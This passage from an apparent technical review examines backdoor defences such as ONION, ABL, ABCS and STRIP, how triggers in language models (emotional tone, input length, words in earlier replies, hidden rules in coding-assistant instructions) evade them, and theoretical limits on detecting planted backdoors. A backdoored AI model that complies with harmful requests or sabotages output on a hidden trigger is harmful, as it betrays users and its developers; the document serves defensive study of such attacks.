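Here *Hₜ*(*x*) is the rescaled entropy of image *x* in epoch *t*, and *T* is the number of epochs. Averaging over epochs preserves the difference between images learned early and late, which disappears by the end of training. Suppose an image has an entropy of 0.8 until the model learns it and 0.05 afterwards. A poisoned image learned after five epochs averages 0.14 and a clean image learned after 25 averages 0.52, although both have an entropy of 0.05 in the last epoch.

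Before it starts averaging, ABCS trains for ten epochs to decide how many images to keep. In each of the 40 epochs that follow, it also makes the model less sure of the images that already have high entropy, which widens the gap. It does this with a softer target rather than gradient ascent. On CIFAR-10, the target is a probability of 19% for the given label and 9% for each of the others. The loss therefore has a natural stopping point, which ABL's unlearning lacks.

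On CIFAR-10, ABCS kept about 55% of the images, and at most 0.54% of those were poisoned. The average ASR over eight attacks was 1.8%, and the highest was 5.7%, for Adaptive Blend. Clean accuracy was 94.4%, the same as without a defence. On unpoisoned data, ABCS did not reduce accuracy on CIFAR-10 and reduced it by one point on Tiny-ImageNet. The whole process took about as long as ordinary training because the final model trains on fewer images.

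ABCS also worked on text. With BERT on film-review sentences, it left an ASR of 4.9% for a rare-word trigger and 12.7% for a syntax trigger, which ONION cannot remove.

The method still assumes that the model becomes confident about poisoned examples early, and Zhao and Wressnegger acknowledge that they have no theoretical guarantee of this. An attacker can make this assumption less reliable by giving some poisoned images random labels. When half of them had random labels, the Dynamic attack had an ASR of 30% after ABCS. But the random labels also reduced the ASR without a defence, from nearly 100% to 71%.

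### Comparing the successors

Each new method did best in the paper that introduced it. The table shows the average ASR on CIFAR-10 in three settings. The attacks and networks differ, so figures are directly comparable only within each of the last two columns.

| Defence | Its own paper | Xu and colleagues, eleven attacks | 2026 paper, eight attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABL | 7.7% | 43.7% | 25.6% |
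| ASD | 1.1% | 45.7% | 8.8% |
| PIPD | – | 20.3% | – |
| HARVEY | 0.9% | – | 15.3% |
| CGD | 0.2% | 0.2% | – |
| ABCS | 1.8% | – | 1.8% |

ABL, ASD and HARVEY all did much worse when other attacks were added. The figures for CGD and ABCS come only from their own papers, so they may not hold for attacks those papers didn't test. There is better evidence that later methods improve clean accuracy. ASD, PIPD and HARVEY all stayed above 91% on CIFAR-10 even in tests run for a later paper, while ABL averaged about 88%.

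## Do ONION and ABL carry over to large language models?

Most of the evidence so far comes from classifiers of short texts and small images. Large language models can read prompts many pages long, and they answer in free text. Their developers train them on far more data than any of the datasets above contain, and most of their users never train them.

A successful attack is harder to define when a model writes free text, because there is no single target label. The attacker may want a fixed reply, a harmful answer or gibberish. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* counts an attack on an instruction-following model as successful if the reply has a BERTScore (an automatic measure of how close two texts are in meaning) above 0.85 against the attacker's chosen reply. By the same rule, a clean Llama 2 model is only 18% accurate, because a good answer can differ a lot from the reference answer. Clean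 accuracy measured this way is therefore a poor guide to how much a defence harms the model.

Many users cannot retrain the model either. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (Hasan and Hossain, 2026) describes a user who downloads a fine-tuned model from a public repository and has no training data, no clean weights to compare it with, and no knowledge of the trigger. This user can run ONION but not ABL. ONION is still a common baseline for new defences, including those in *Probe before You Talk* (2025) and *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026).

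### ONION and word triggers

The widest set of ONION results on generative models comes from *When Emotion Becomes Trigger*. Its main tests use four models of about 7 billion parameters (Llama 2, Vicuna, Qwen2.5 and Mistral), fine-tuned on data with a 1% poisoning rate. ONION's threshold was expected to flag about 5% of clean texts. The table gives the range of ASRs across the four models on TREC, a dataset of questions that the models classify by the type of answer required.

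| Trigger | ASR, no defence | ASR, ONION | Share of texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate words | 82–99% | 2–50% | 52.4% |
| Fixed phrase | 99–100% | 98–100% | 5.8% |
| Sentence structure | 98–100% | 98–100% | 2.4% |
| Emotional style | 100% | 100% | 5.8% |
| None (clean texts) | – | – | 5.8% |

ONION had a real effect only on the two-word trigger. That backdoor activates only when both words are present, so deleting either one stops it.

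ONION flagged about half of the texts with the two-word trigger on both TREC and news, and in most cases about half of the successful attacks survived. This is expected, because ONION's deletions depend on GPT-2 and not on the model that receives the text. On general instructions, ONION flagged only 9.7% of the triggered texts, yet the ASR on Llama 2 fell from 90% to 12%. These figures are hard to reconcile, because ONION can stop an attack only in a text that it changes, so the 12% is weak evidence that ONION works well on instructions.

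According to Hasan and Hossain, however, neither ONION nor IMBERT protected against the same attack in the study that introduced it. Different thresholds could explain the conflict, as they did on film reviews.

Even a single trigger word is hard for ONION to find in a long prompt. *Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks* (2025) applies ONION's scoring to prompts for agents, which are language models that carry out tasks in several steps. The trigger ranked about 21st by suspicion score on average, with a standard deviation of 11, so ONION would have had to delete some 20 other words first. Such prompts probably contain many names and commands to which GPT-2 assigns low probability, and each outlier also has less effect on perplexity in a long text.

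*Probe before You Talk* includes a baseline that deletes words but, instead of using perplexity, measures how much the victim model's reply changes when a word is missing, again with BERTScore. This could find a fluent trigger word that GPT-2 would miss. It cannot handle a trigger of several words, and the large model must write a new reply for every deletion, which takes far more compute than scoring with GPT-2.

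### Triggers with no odd word to delete

For the fixed phrase and the emotional style, ONION flagged triggered questions exactly as often as clean ones. The sentence-structure trigger made ONION less likely to flag a question. On general instructions, the emotional style had an attack success rate of 97% to 99.9% after ONION was applied on six models, including newer ones such as Qwen3.

A simpler filter for shouting and emoji would not help either. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* also tested emotional prompts with the emphatic capitals, repeated punctuation and emoji removed, and the ASR still averaged 93%. Rewriting the prompts in a neutral tone reduced it to zero, so a defence that did this to every prompt might stop the attack, but the defender would have to suspect that tone was the trigger.

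Lowering the threshold makes ONION delete more words but doesn't make it much better at choosing which ones. *TrapVLA* tests a range of thresholds on 148 robot instructions with fluent triggers. At −5, ONION removed at least one trigger word from 57% of the instructions, but it also removed words that belonged to the task from 98.6%. It didn't remove a whole trigger at any threshold, and at 2 or above it detected nothing.

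The trigger in *MetaBackdoor* is the length of the input, not its wording, so an ordinary conversation can activate the backdoor just by getting long enough. The texts in the ONION test averaged 100 tokens, and the attack success rate (ASR) was 100% without a defence. The thresholds below follow the sign convention of Qi and colleagues.

| Threshold | Average length after ONION | ASR after ONION |
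|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98.4 tokens | 98.9% |
| 5 | 95.8 tokens | 95.8% |
| 2 | 89.9 tokens | 90.5% |

Even the strictest of these thresholds left the ASR at 90.5%. The ASR dropped slightly because ONION's deletions shortened some texts below the activation length, not because ONION found a trigger. The triggered texts are ordinary prose, so ONION would presumably delete about a tenth of a harmless text too.

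The trigger can also appear in the model's own earlier replies. *The Model Plants the Trigger* (Zhang, Guan et al., 2026) studied backdoors that make a model comply with a harmful request if its previous reply contained a particular ordinary word. The study tested Llama 2, Mistral, Gemma and DeepSeek-R1 at poisoning rates of 5% to 20%. The attacks succeeded 84% to 100% of the time both with and without ONION, and 82% to 100% of the time with RAP.

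These percentages are consistent with tests of about 100 conversations each, with the trigger word appearing between 27 and 65 times per test, so differences of several points may be noise. The overall result is not in doubt, because the user's messages contain no trigger for ONION to remove. Running ONION on the whole conversation would probably change little, since the trigger word fits naturally into the reply.

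### How the choice of cases affects these results

The figures for emotional style, robot instructions, input length and earlier answers come from papers that propose an attack. Researchers proposing an attack have a reason to choose triggers that existing defences miss, and to include ONION because it is likely to fail. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* also attacks its models with a single rare word, the kind of trigger ONION was designed for, but leaves that attack out of its ONION results. The agent result comes from a paper proposing a rival defence, which creates a similar incentive.

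The results are good evidence that an attacker who knows about ONION can avoid it, but a poor guide to how often it would fail against other attackers. The thresholds are also hard to compare, because Zhang and colleagues give the rule for deleting words but no threshold value, while *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* fixes the false-alarm rate. Fixing that rate is the most useful choice for a real defender.

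Most of the victim models are small by current standards, but this matters less for ONION than for other defences, because its deletions do not depend on the victim model. A larger model could still respond differently to the remaining words.

### Code and written instructions

For program code, researchers usually run ONION with CodeGPT instead of GPT-2. *Poisoned Source Code Detection in Code Models* (2025) compares this version with a detector trained to recognise poisoned code. The trained detector did better against the attacks DAMP and ALERT, and its clearest gain was in the share of DAMP's poisoned samples it caught. Unlike deleting a word from a film review, deleting a variable name can break a program, which matters if the model has to complete or repair it.

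*Securing Code Understanding* (2026) describes a related filter that cleans the training data instead. The filter uses a simple statistical model of code to find tokens whose removal improves perplexity, then discards every training sample that contains them. Discarding whole samples avoids the leftover trigger words that weakened ONION\*. The paper also tests several defences on natural backdoors, which are similar weaknesses that arise without an attacker, and finds that most do not work consistently across tasks and models.

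Many companies let customers build an assistant by writing instructions for a general model. In other attacks, the person writing those instructions hides a malicious rule in them, without changing the model or its training data. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested such rules in coding assistants based on GPT-5.4 in *Breaking Customized LLMs for Coding*. They ran ONION with CodeGPT on the instructions before deployment.

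| Coding task | ASR, no defence | ASR, ONION | Hidden rules that escaped detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding security flaws | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Writing comments | 100% | 85% | 80% |
| Writing web-page code | 100% | 73% | 40% |
| Writing database code | 75% | 50% | 40% |

ONION did have some effect on the two code-writing tasks, but the share of programs that passed their tests also fell, from 72% to 66% for web pages and from 71% to 62% for databases. The study's false positive rate of zero measures how often the backdoor activated on clean inputs, not how often ONION wrongly flags honest instructions, which a company checking thousands of assistants would need to know. ABL can't be used here because there is no poisoned training data.

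### STRIP on free text

STRIP calculates entropy over a set of classes, so *MetaBackdoor* uses the model's probabilities for the first token of its reply. The test model, Gemma-3-4B, had a backdoor that activated on inputs of 90 tokens or more. STRIP made 15 perturbed copies of each input, adding about 60 tokens of unrelated clean text to each copy.

| Original length in tokens | Mean entropy, clean model | Mean entropy, backdoored model |
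|---|---|---|
| 25–34 | 0.98 | 1.04 |
| 45–54 | 0.87 | 0.42 |
| 65–70 | 0.79 | 0.01 |

The entropy collapsed for the longer inputs because the added text took them well past 90 tokens. None of these inputs was long enough to activate the backdoor by itself. Low entropy therefore showed that the model had a backdoor, but STRIP would have rejected harmless texts of 65 tokens if used as a filter. If a backdoor activates only at one exact length, the added text can push an input past that length and keep the entropy from dropping.

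### ABL in fine-tuning

Direct tests of ABL on generative language models are very hard to find, so its value there must largely be inferred. Instruction fine-tuning is the setting most like the original one. In *When Emotion Becomes Trigger*, the instruction dataset had about 36,400 training examples, of which 364 were poisoned. An isolation rate of 1% would also isolate 364 examples, and in principle all of them could be poisoned. The poisoned examples all have the same target reply, so the loss on them might well fall early.

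Other backdoors have no such shared reply. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present and refuse them otherwise. Each poisoned example had its own harmful answer. All of these answers comply with the request, which the model may settle in the first few words, but it still has to learn the rest of each answer separately. A loss averaged over the whole answer would probably fall much less sharply than the loss on a single label. LGA's threshold of 0.5 nats, which Li and colleagues chose for image classes, would also need retuning.

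Some related methods share ABL's aim but use a different measure. *Backdoor Token Unlearning* (2025) first trains only a language model's word embeddings. The embeddings of trigger words change in a distinctive way, which the method uses to identify those words and weaken the backdoor during training. It worked against four attacks on pretrained language models, but the paper leaves open whether it would work on more advanced models.

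*GradSentry* (2026) comes closest to ABL's isolation stage. It calculates a gradient for each fine-tuning example, which describes how training on that example would change the model's parameters. It then uses the entropy of the gradient's singular values to measure how evenly the gradient is spread over independent directions. Poisoned examples had higher entropy than clean ones, so the method discards examples whose entropy is above a threshold chosen from the dataset itself. It worked across several datasets, attacks and poisoning rates. However, calculating a separate gradient for each example takes a lot of memory, and the experiments cover only supervised fine-tuning.

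Filters that worked on older models do not always transfer. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* also tests CUBE on the TREC training data, which contained 55 poisoned questions for each attack. CUBE found nine of the 55 for the two-word trigger and none for four other attacks, and it discarded up to 15% of the clean questions. The poisoned examples may have been too few to form a separate cluster.

ABL is meant for defenders who have no triggered example, but a defender who has one can search the training data for similar examples. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) finds that comparing the model's internal representations works better for this than influence functions, which estimate how much each training example affected a given output. The difference was largest when the data contained several kinds of trigger.

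### A 1% isolated set in pretraining

Poisoned text can be a very small part of the pretraining data. A study by Souly and colleagues, a joint project of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, covered 72 models. At every model size, 250 poisoned documents, about 420,000 tokens in total, were enough to teach the model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase.

The next table shows what ABL's default isolation rate would mean for these models, which trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. The last column assumes a perfect ranking that puts every poisoned token in the isolated set.

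| Model size | Training text | Isolated set (1%) | Highest possible share of poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion tokens | 120 million tokens | 0.35% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion tokens | 400 million tokens | 0.11% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion tokens | 1.4 billion tokens | 0.03% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | 2.6 billion tokens | 0.016% |

For the largest model, at least 99.98% of the isolated text would be clean. GGA would raise the loss on almost 2.6 billion clean tokens to remove 420,000 poisoned ones. Low poisoning rates cause the same problem on images, but it is far more severe here. Isolating less text would require a much more accurate ranking. If the other documents are as long as the poisoned ones, the dataset has about 155 million documents, and ABL would have to find the 250 poisoned ones.

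The ranking would probably also point the wrong way for this attack. Each poisoned document contains on average about 650 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of roughly 200,000. Even a model that has learned the backdoor perfectly can't predict which random token comes next. The lowest loss it can expect on the gibberish is therefore about

650 × ln 200,000 ≈ 7,900 nats

The training models split the same text into smaller pieces, so a document averages 1,680 tokens. The average loss is then at least 4.7 nats per token, or a perplexity of about 110, even if the rest of the document added no loss. A trained model predicts ordinary text much better than that, so the poisoned documents would be among those with the highest loss. ABL isolates the documents with the lowest loss, so it would be more likely to pick out licences, page templates and other repeated text.

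A filter for high-loss documents might catch this gibberish, but it would not catch every backdoor. In another experiment, Souly and colleagues taught a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger. German text is predictable once the switch has happened, so these documents may not rank near the top or bottom by loss.

Pretraining also usually goes through the data only once, whereas Li and colleagues trained for 20 epochs before ranking the images. Ranking 260 billion tokens would require another pass through the data, using about a third as much compute as the original training.

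Adding clean data does not reliably dilute the poison. Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share in fine-tuning too. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (*Homeopathic Learning*, 2026) found that clean examples can even make a backdoor stronger. A model fine-tuned on a small poisoned set alone sometimes failed to learn the backdoor, but a model fine-tuned on the same set mixed with clean examples of the same task and format learned it reliably. The model learned from the clean examples that the bad behaviour went with the trigger, not the task. A defender who isolates a suspicious set and trains a test model on it could therefore wrongly conclude that the set is harmless.

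### What recent evaluations use instead

Recent tests on generative models more often use defences designed for such models. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) uses CROW and CleanGen. CROW fine-tunes the finished model to keep its internal states consistent from layer to layer. CleanGen compares the model's token probabilities with those of a second model during generation and replaces suspicious tokens. In *When Emotion Becomes Trigger*, CleanGen reduced the ASR to zero for a two-word trigger, a sentence-structure trigger and an emotional trigger, but it had access to a trusted reference model fine-tuned for the same task. *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026) tests CROW and another repair method, BEEAR, on Qwen2.5 with news texts. Both cut the ASR of dirty-label attacks to between 7% and 16%, but left that of clean-label attacks at 86% to 91%.

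## Can any defence work without assuming something about the trigger?

Qi and colleagues described ONION as the first method that could handle all the situations in which an attacker might backdoor a text model. They meant only stages of the model's life cycle, not kinds of trigger, and they based the method on the fact that almost all text attacks known at the time inserted words unrelated to the context. Li and colleagues wrote that ABL needs no prior knowledge of how the poisoned data is distributed, but they meant only that the defender does not know which examples are poisoned, or how many.

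ONION and ABL can each defend against many triggers without knowing which one was used, but not against all of them, because each assumes something about the trigger. ONION can handle "cf" or "mn" as long as the word is out of place in the text. ABL works whether the trigger is a yellow square or a checkerboard, but the model must learn it early in training.

### Planted cues and natural ones

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that no defence can work without assuming something about the trigger. They pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet and kept the correct labels. Models trained on this data were more likely to predict "cat" when a hat appeared in a picture of something else.

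A second dataset could contain exactly the same pictures because some owners really did put hats on their cats. An algorithm that has only the data must treat both datasets alike. If it deletes the cats in hats, it discards legitimate data from the second dataset, and if it keeps them, it leaves the poisoned data in the first.

Some cues work as triggers even though no attacker planted them. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ImageNet classifier label it "tennis ball", and adding antlers to CIFAR-10 animals makes "deer" more likely. Antlers are a good reason to call an animal a deer, so a defender who removed every such cue would make the model worse. Other cues could be considered faults whoever caused them, such as a hat that makes a model mistake a dog for a cat. Deciding which cues are legitimate takes knowledge that the dataset doesn't contain.

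Khaddaj and colleagues make this case mainly through examples. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion from a formal statistical definition of detection. Under very general assumptions, no detector can work against every attack unless it uses some information about the data or the attacker's strategy.

Khaddaj and colleagues also sort existing defences by what they assume, and give a way to break each assumption.

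| Assumption | Example of a defence | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned examples look different inside the model | Spectral Signatures | An attack designed to make them look alike |
| The trigger is small | Neural Cleanse | A large but natural-looking trigger, such as a hat |
| Poisoned examples don't help the model on clean data | Inverse self-paced learning (ISPL) | Some clean-label attacks |
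| Common features are enough to learn the clean task | Voting among models trained on separate parts of the data | A task that depends on rare examples |

The voting defence can guarantee that a limited number of poisoned examples will not change a prediction. But its accuracy can stay competitive only if that number is small, because many useful features occur in just a few examples.

### Assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature

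Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. A feature here is anything that an image either has or lacks, such as a hat or a red square. Let *g*(*k*) be the average model output on images with the feature when exactly *k* other training images have it. The output is a margin, which measures how strongly the model favours the image's given label. The strength of the feature is the gain from one more example:

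*s*(*k*) = *g*(*k* + 1) − *g*(*k*)

This assumption follows partly from what a successful attack requires. A model trained without poisoned examples should rarely give triggered images the target label, so *g*(0) is low. Training on all the poisoned examples should make it do so almost always, which means *g* must rise steeply somewhere in between. If a natural feature is even stronger than the attacker's trigger, it would make a better trigger, and a defence would have no reason to single out the attacker's.

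The detector looks for images that strongly reinforce each other.

1. It trains 100,000 models, each on a random half of the training images.
2. For each image, it fits a linear formula that predicts the models' output on that image from which other images were in the training half. The formula gives every other image a weight, which estimates how much that image helps.
3. It searches for a group whose members help one another much more than outside images do. The estimated strength of a group is the average weight its members give each other, minus the average weight they give to images outside it.
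4. An exact search would take too long, so the detector starts from random groups and swaps images in and out while the score improves. It repeats this 1,000 times for each of several group sizes.
5. It removes the 10% of images that turn up most often in the resulting groups, with more weight for small groups, and trains a new model on the rest.

Khaddaj and colleagues tested the method on eight versions of dirty-label and clean-label attacks on CIFAR-10, with poisoning rates from 1.5% to 10%. Without a defence, the models classified between 11% and 76% of triggered images correctly. With the method, they classified 83% to 85% correctly, and clean accuracy fell by 1.6 to 3.3 points.

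ISPL did slightly better than the strongest-feature method on triggered images in six of the eight tests and lost less clean accuracy in all eight. But in one clean-label test, ISPL reached only 71% on triggered images, compared with 85% for the strongest-feature method. The strongest-feature method is therefore more consistent, but the defender must train 100,000 models to use it. It also discards many clean images, and on an unpoisoned dataset it would presumably remove images with the strongest natural feature.

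### Strongest feature or first learned?

Li and colleagues similarly justify ABL's premise by what a successful attack requires. But ABL measures how early in a single training run a model learns an example, while Khaddaj and colleagues measure how much one more poisoned example changes the result across many runs.

More poison usually helps ABL, but Khaddaj and colleagues found that it can make the trigger harder for their own method to detect. In one test with 2,500 poisoned images, a random half of the dataset contained about 1,250 of them, enough for the model to learn the trigger so well that another example made no difference. The trigger's measured strength was therefore close to zero, and this measure separated poisoned images from clean ones with an AUROC of only 61%. When they trained on random 30% subsets instead, with about 750 poisoned images in each, the AUROC rose to 99%.

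The justification for the strongest-feature assumption doesn't rule out this failure. It shows that the output must rise steeply at some number of poisoned examples, but the detector measures the rise at only one such number. A defender doesn't know in advance which subset size will work.

A trigger can also be strong without being the first thing a model learns. In BackdoorBench's test of the clean-label attack CL at a poisoning rate of 5%, ABL isolated no poisoned images. Against a clean-label attack of the same design and rate, the strongest-feature method raised accuracy on triggered images from 42% to 85%. The two tests used different networks and implementations, so the comparison is only suggestive.

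### A game between attacker and defender

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study what a defender could guarantee against an attacker who can rewrite the model itself. They consider functions that answer 0 or 1, and define the problem as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an honest function *f* from a known class.
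2. A trigger *x*\* is drawn at random from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function *f*\* from the same class. It must give a different answer from *f* on the trigger, but may differ from *f* on at most a share *ε* of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either *f* with a random input or *f*\* with the trigger, with equal probability, and must decide which.

The defender can inspect the whole function and test it on random inputs. A random guess is right half the time. The task resembles that of STRIP or DAN, which judge one incoming input, rather than that of ABL.

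This theory also makes an assumption about the trigger, namely that it is random rather than chosen by the attacker. The attacker must also choose *f* before seeing the trigger. Consider functions that answer 1 on a single special input and 0 on everything else. If the attacker saw the trigger first, they could make it the special input of *f* and give *f*\* a different special input at random. Whether the function was *f* or *f*\*, the defender would see a function with one special input, together with an unrelated input on which it answers 0, so no test could tell the two cases apart.

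With a random trigger, the result depends on the flexibility of the class. Its VC dimension, *d*, is the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible combination of answers. If the defender has unlimited computing time, the best achievable probability of winning is

max(½, 1 − Θ(*dε*))

where Θ(*dε*) means a quantity proportional to *dε*, up to constant factors. The defender can win almost every time only if *ε* is much smaller than 1/*d*.

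A backdoor is easier to detect when it changes fewer answers, because functions in an inflexible class follow patterns, and one that breaks its pattern almost nowhere except on the trigger has to be unusual. The defender can collect about 1/(5*ε*) random inputs with the function's own answers and use them to predict its answer on the suspicious input. The sample is small enough that it will probably miss every input on which *f* and *f*\* differ. The defender repeats this with new samples and rejects the input if most of the predictions differ from the function's answer.

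With *d* = 10 and *ε* = 1/100,000, each sample has about 20,000 inputs, and the proof guarantees that the defender wins with at least 99.8% probability. With *d* at one million, it guarantees better odds than guessing only if *ε* is below about one in 30 million. Ordinary poisoned models are far above that limit. In the benchmark by Cui and colleagues, the accuracy of a backdoored BERT model differed from that of a clean one by 0.1 percentage points, so the two must have disagreed on at least one ordinary input in 1,000.

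### Learnability and the cryptographic limit

The defender's best prediction method can take exponential time. Christiano and colleagues therefore also ask what a defender can do in polynomial time, which grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem size. If an efficient algorithm can learn every function in the class from random examples, the defender can use it to make the predictions and so defend efficiently.

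The reverse does not hold in general, and defence can be faster than learning. For example, a decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, a uniformly random input reaches a leaf more than 20 steps down less than 0.1% of the time. If a backdoored tree differs from the original on only one input in 2⁵⁰, and the trigger reached a leaf at most 20 steps down in the original, it must now reach one at least 30 steps down. The defender can check the depth of the leaf an input reaches without learning the rest of the tree.

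Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defence can reliably detect backdoors in all Boolean circuits of polynomial size, which include programs that look encrypted. The proof makes the cryptographic assumptions that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and that efficient indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. Such obfuscation rewrites programs so that no efficient algorithm can tell apart two programs with the same behaviour. The attacker starts with a circuit whose answers look random, flips its answer on the trigger alone and obfuscates the result. An efficient defender can then do barely better than guess, although one with unlimited computing power could detect the change.

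Christiano and colleagues ask the defender to judge individual inputs because an earlier result had ruled out a general test for backdoors in the model itself. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious trainer can backdoor any classifier so that no efficient algorithm can detect the backdoor from queries alone. They proved under similarly standard assumptions that, for certain simple classifiers, no efficient algorithm can detect the backdoor even from the full weights and training data.

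Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extended undetectable backdoors to a class of deep networks. Even unlimited computing power cannot reliably reveal the tampering in these networks. The trainer changes only how the random numbers in the first layer are generated. The proof assumes that this layer stays fixed during training and that later layers stretch or shrink differences between inputs only by a limited amount.

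### An attacker who can only poison data

These results limit what a defender can guarantee against every allowed attack. They don't show that ONION will miss "cf" or that ABL will fail on an ordinary BadNets patch. Neither defence has to establish that a backdoor exists, because both follow the same steps either way. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proves that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it, depending on properties of the correct labels.

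The cryptographic attacks also require control over the model or the randomness in its training. ABL faces an attacker who supplies only data and so has fewer options. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that poisoning influences a model only indirectly and can leave recognisable traces in its internal representations. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) proves, in a formal model of patch attacks, that poisoning can't succeed if the class of models has no spare capacity to memorise the attacker's examples, though large neural networks usually have plenty.

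*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives the most direct argument. If training on poisoned labels teaches a model to recognise triggers, the same training procedure can teach a defender's model to recognise them, using no more labelled examples than the attacker used. A rule too hard for the defender to learn from examples is also too hard for the attacker to plant by poisoning.

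Kaneko tested this on four language models with sequences of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under one rule, a sequence was a trigger if the number in a secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 triggers in the training data, the attacker's models distinguished new triggers from other sequences with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's with 85% to 93%. Under a second rule, which combined all 16 numbers using a secret key, accuracy stayed at chance level (about 50%) for both sides, although the attacker's models had memorised most of their training examples.

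For the syntax and style triggers that evade ONION, the defender's accuracy was also within two points of the attacker's. But Kaneko's defender starts with thousands of labelled examples, including some with triggers, and users of ONION and ABL don't have such examples. The proof also doesn't cover clean-label attacks or attacks that tailor the poisoned inputs to a secret rule.

Both defences also need more than a learnable trigger. A model can learn a biblical style even when no single word is out of place for ONION to remove, and it can learn WaNet's warping too late for ABL to isolate the right images. Kaneko's result also doesn't counter the argument about natural features, because an attacker can paste hats onto correctly labelled cats without access to the model.
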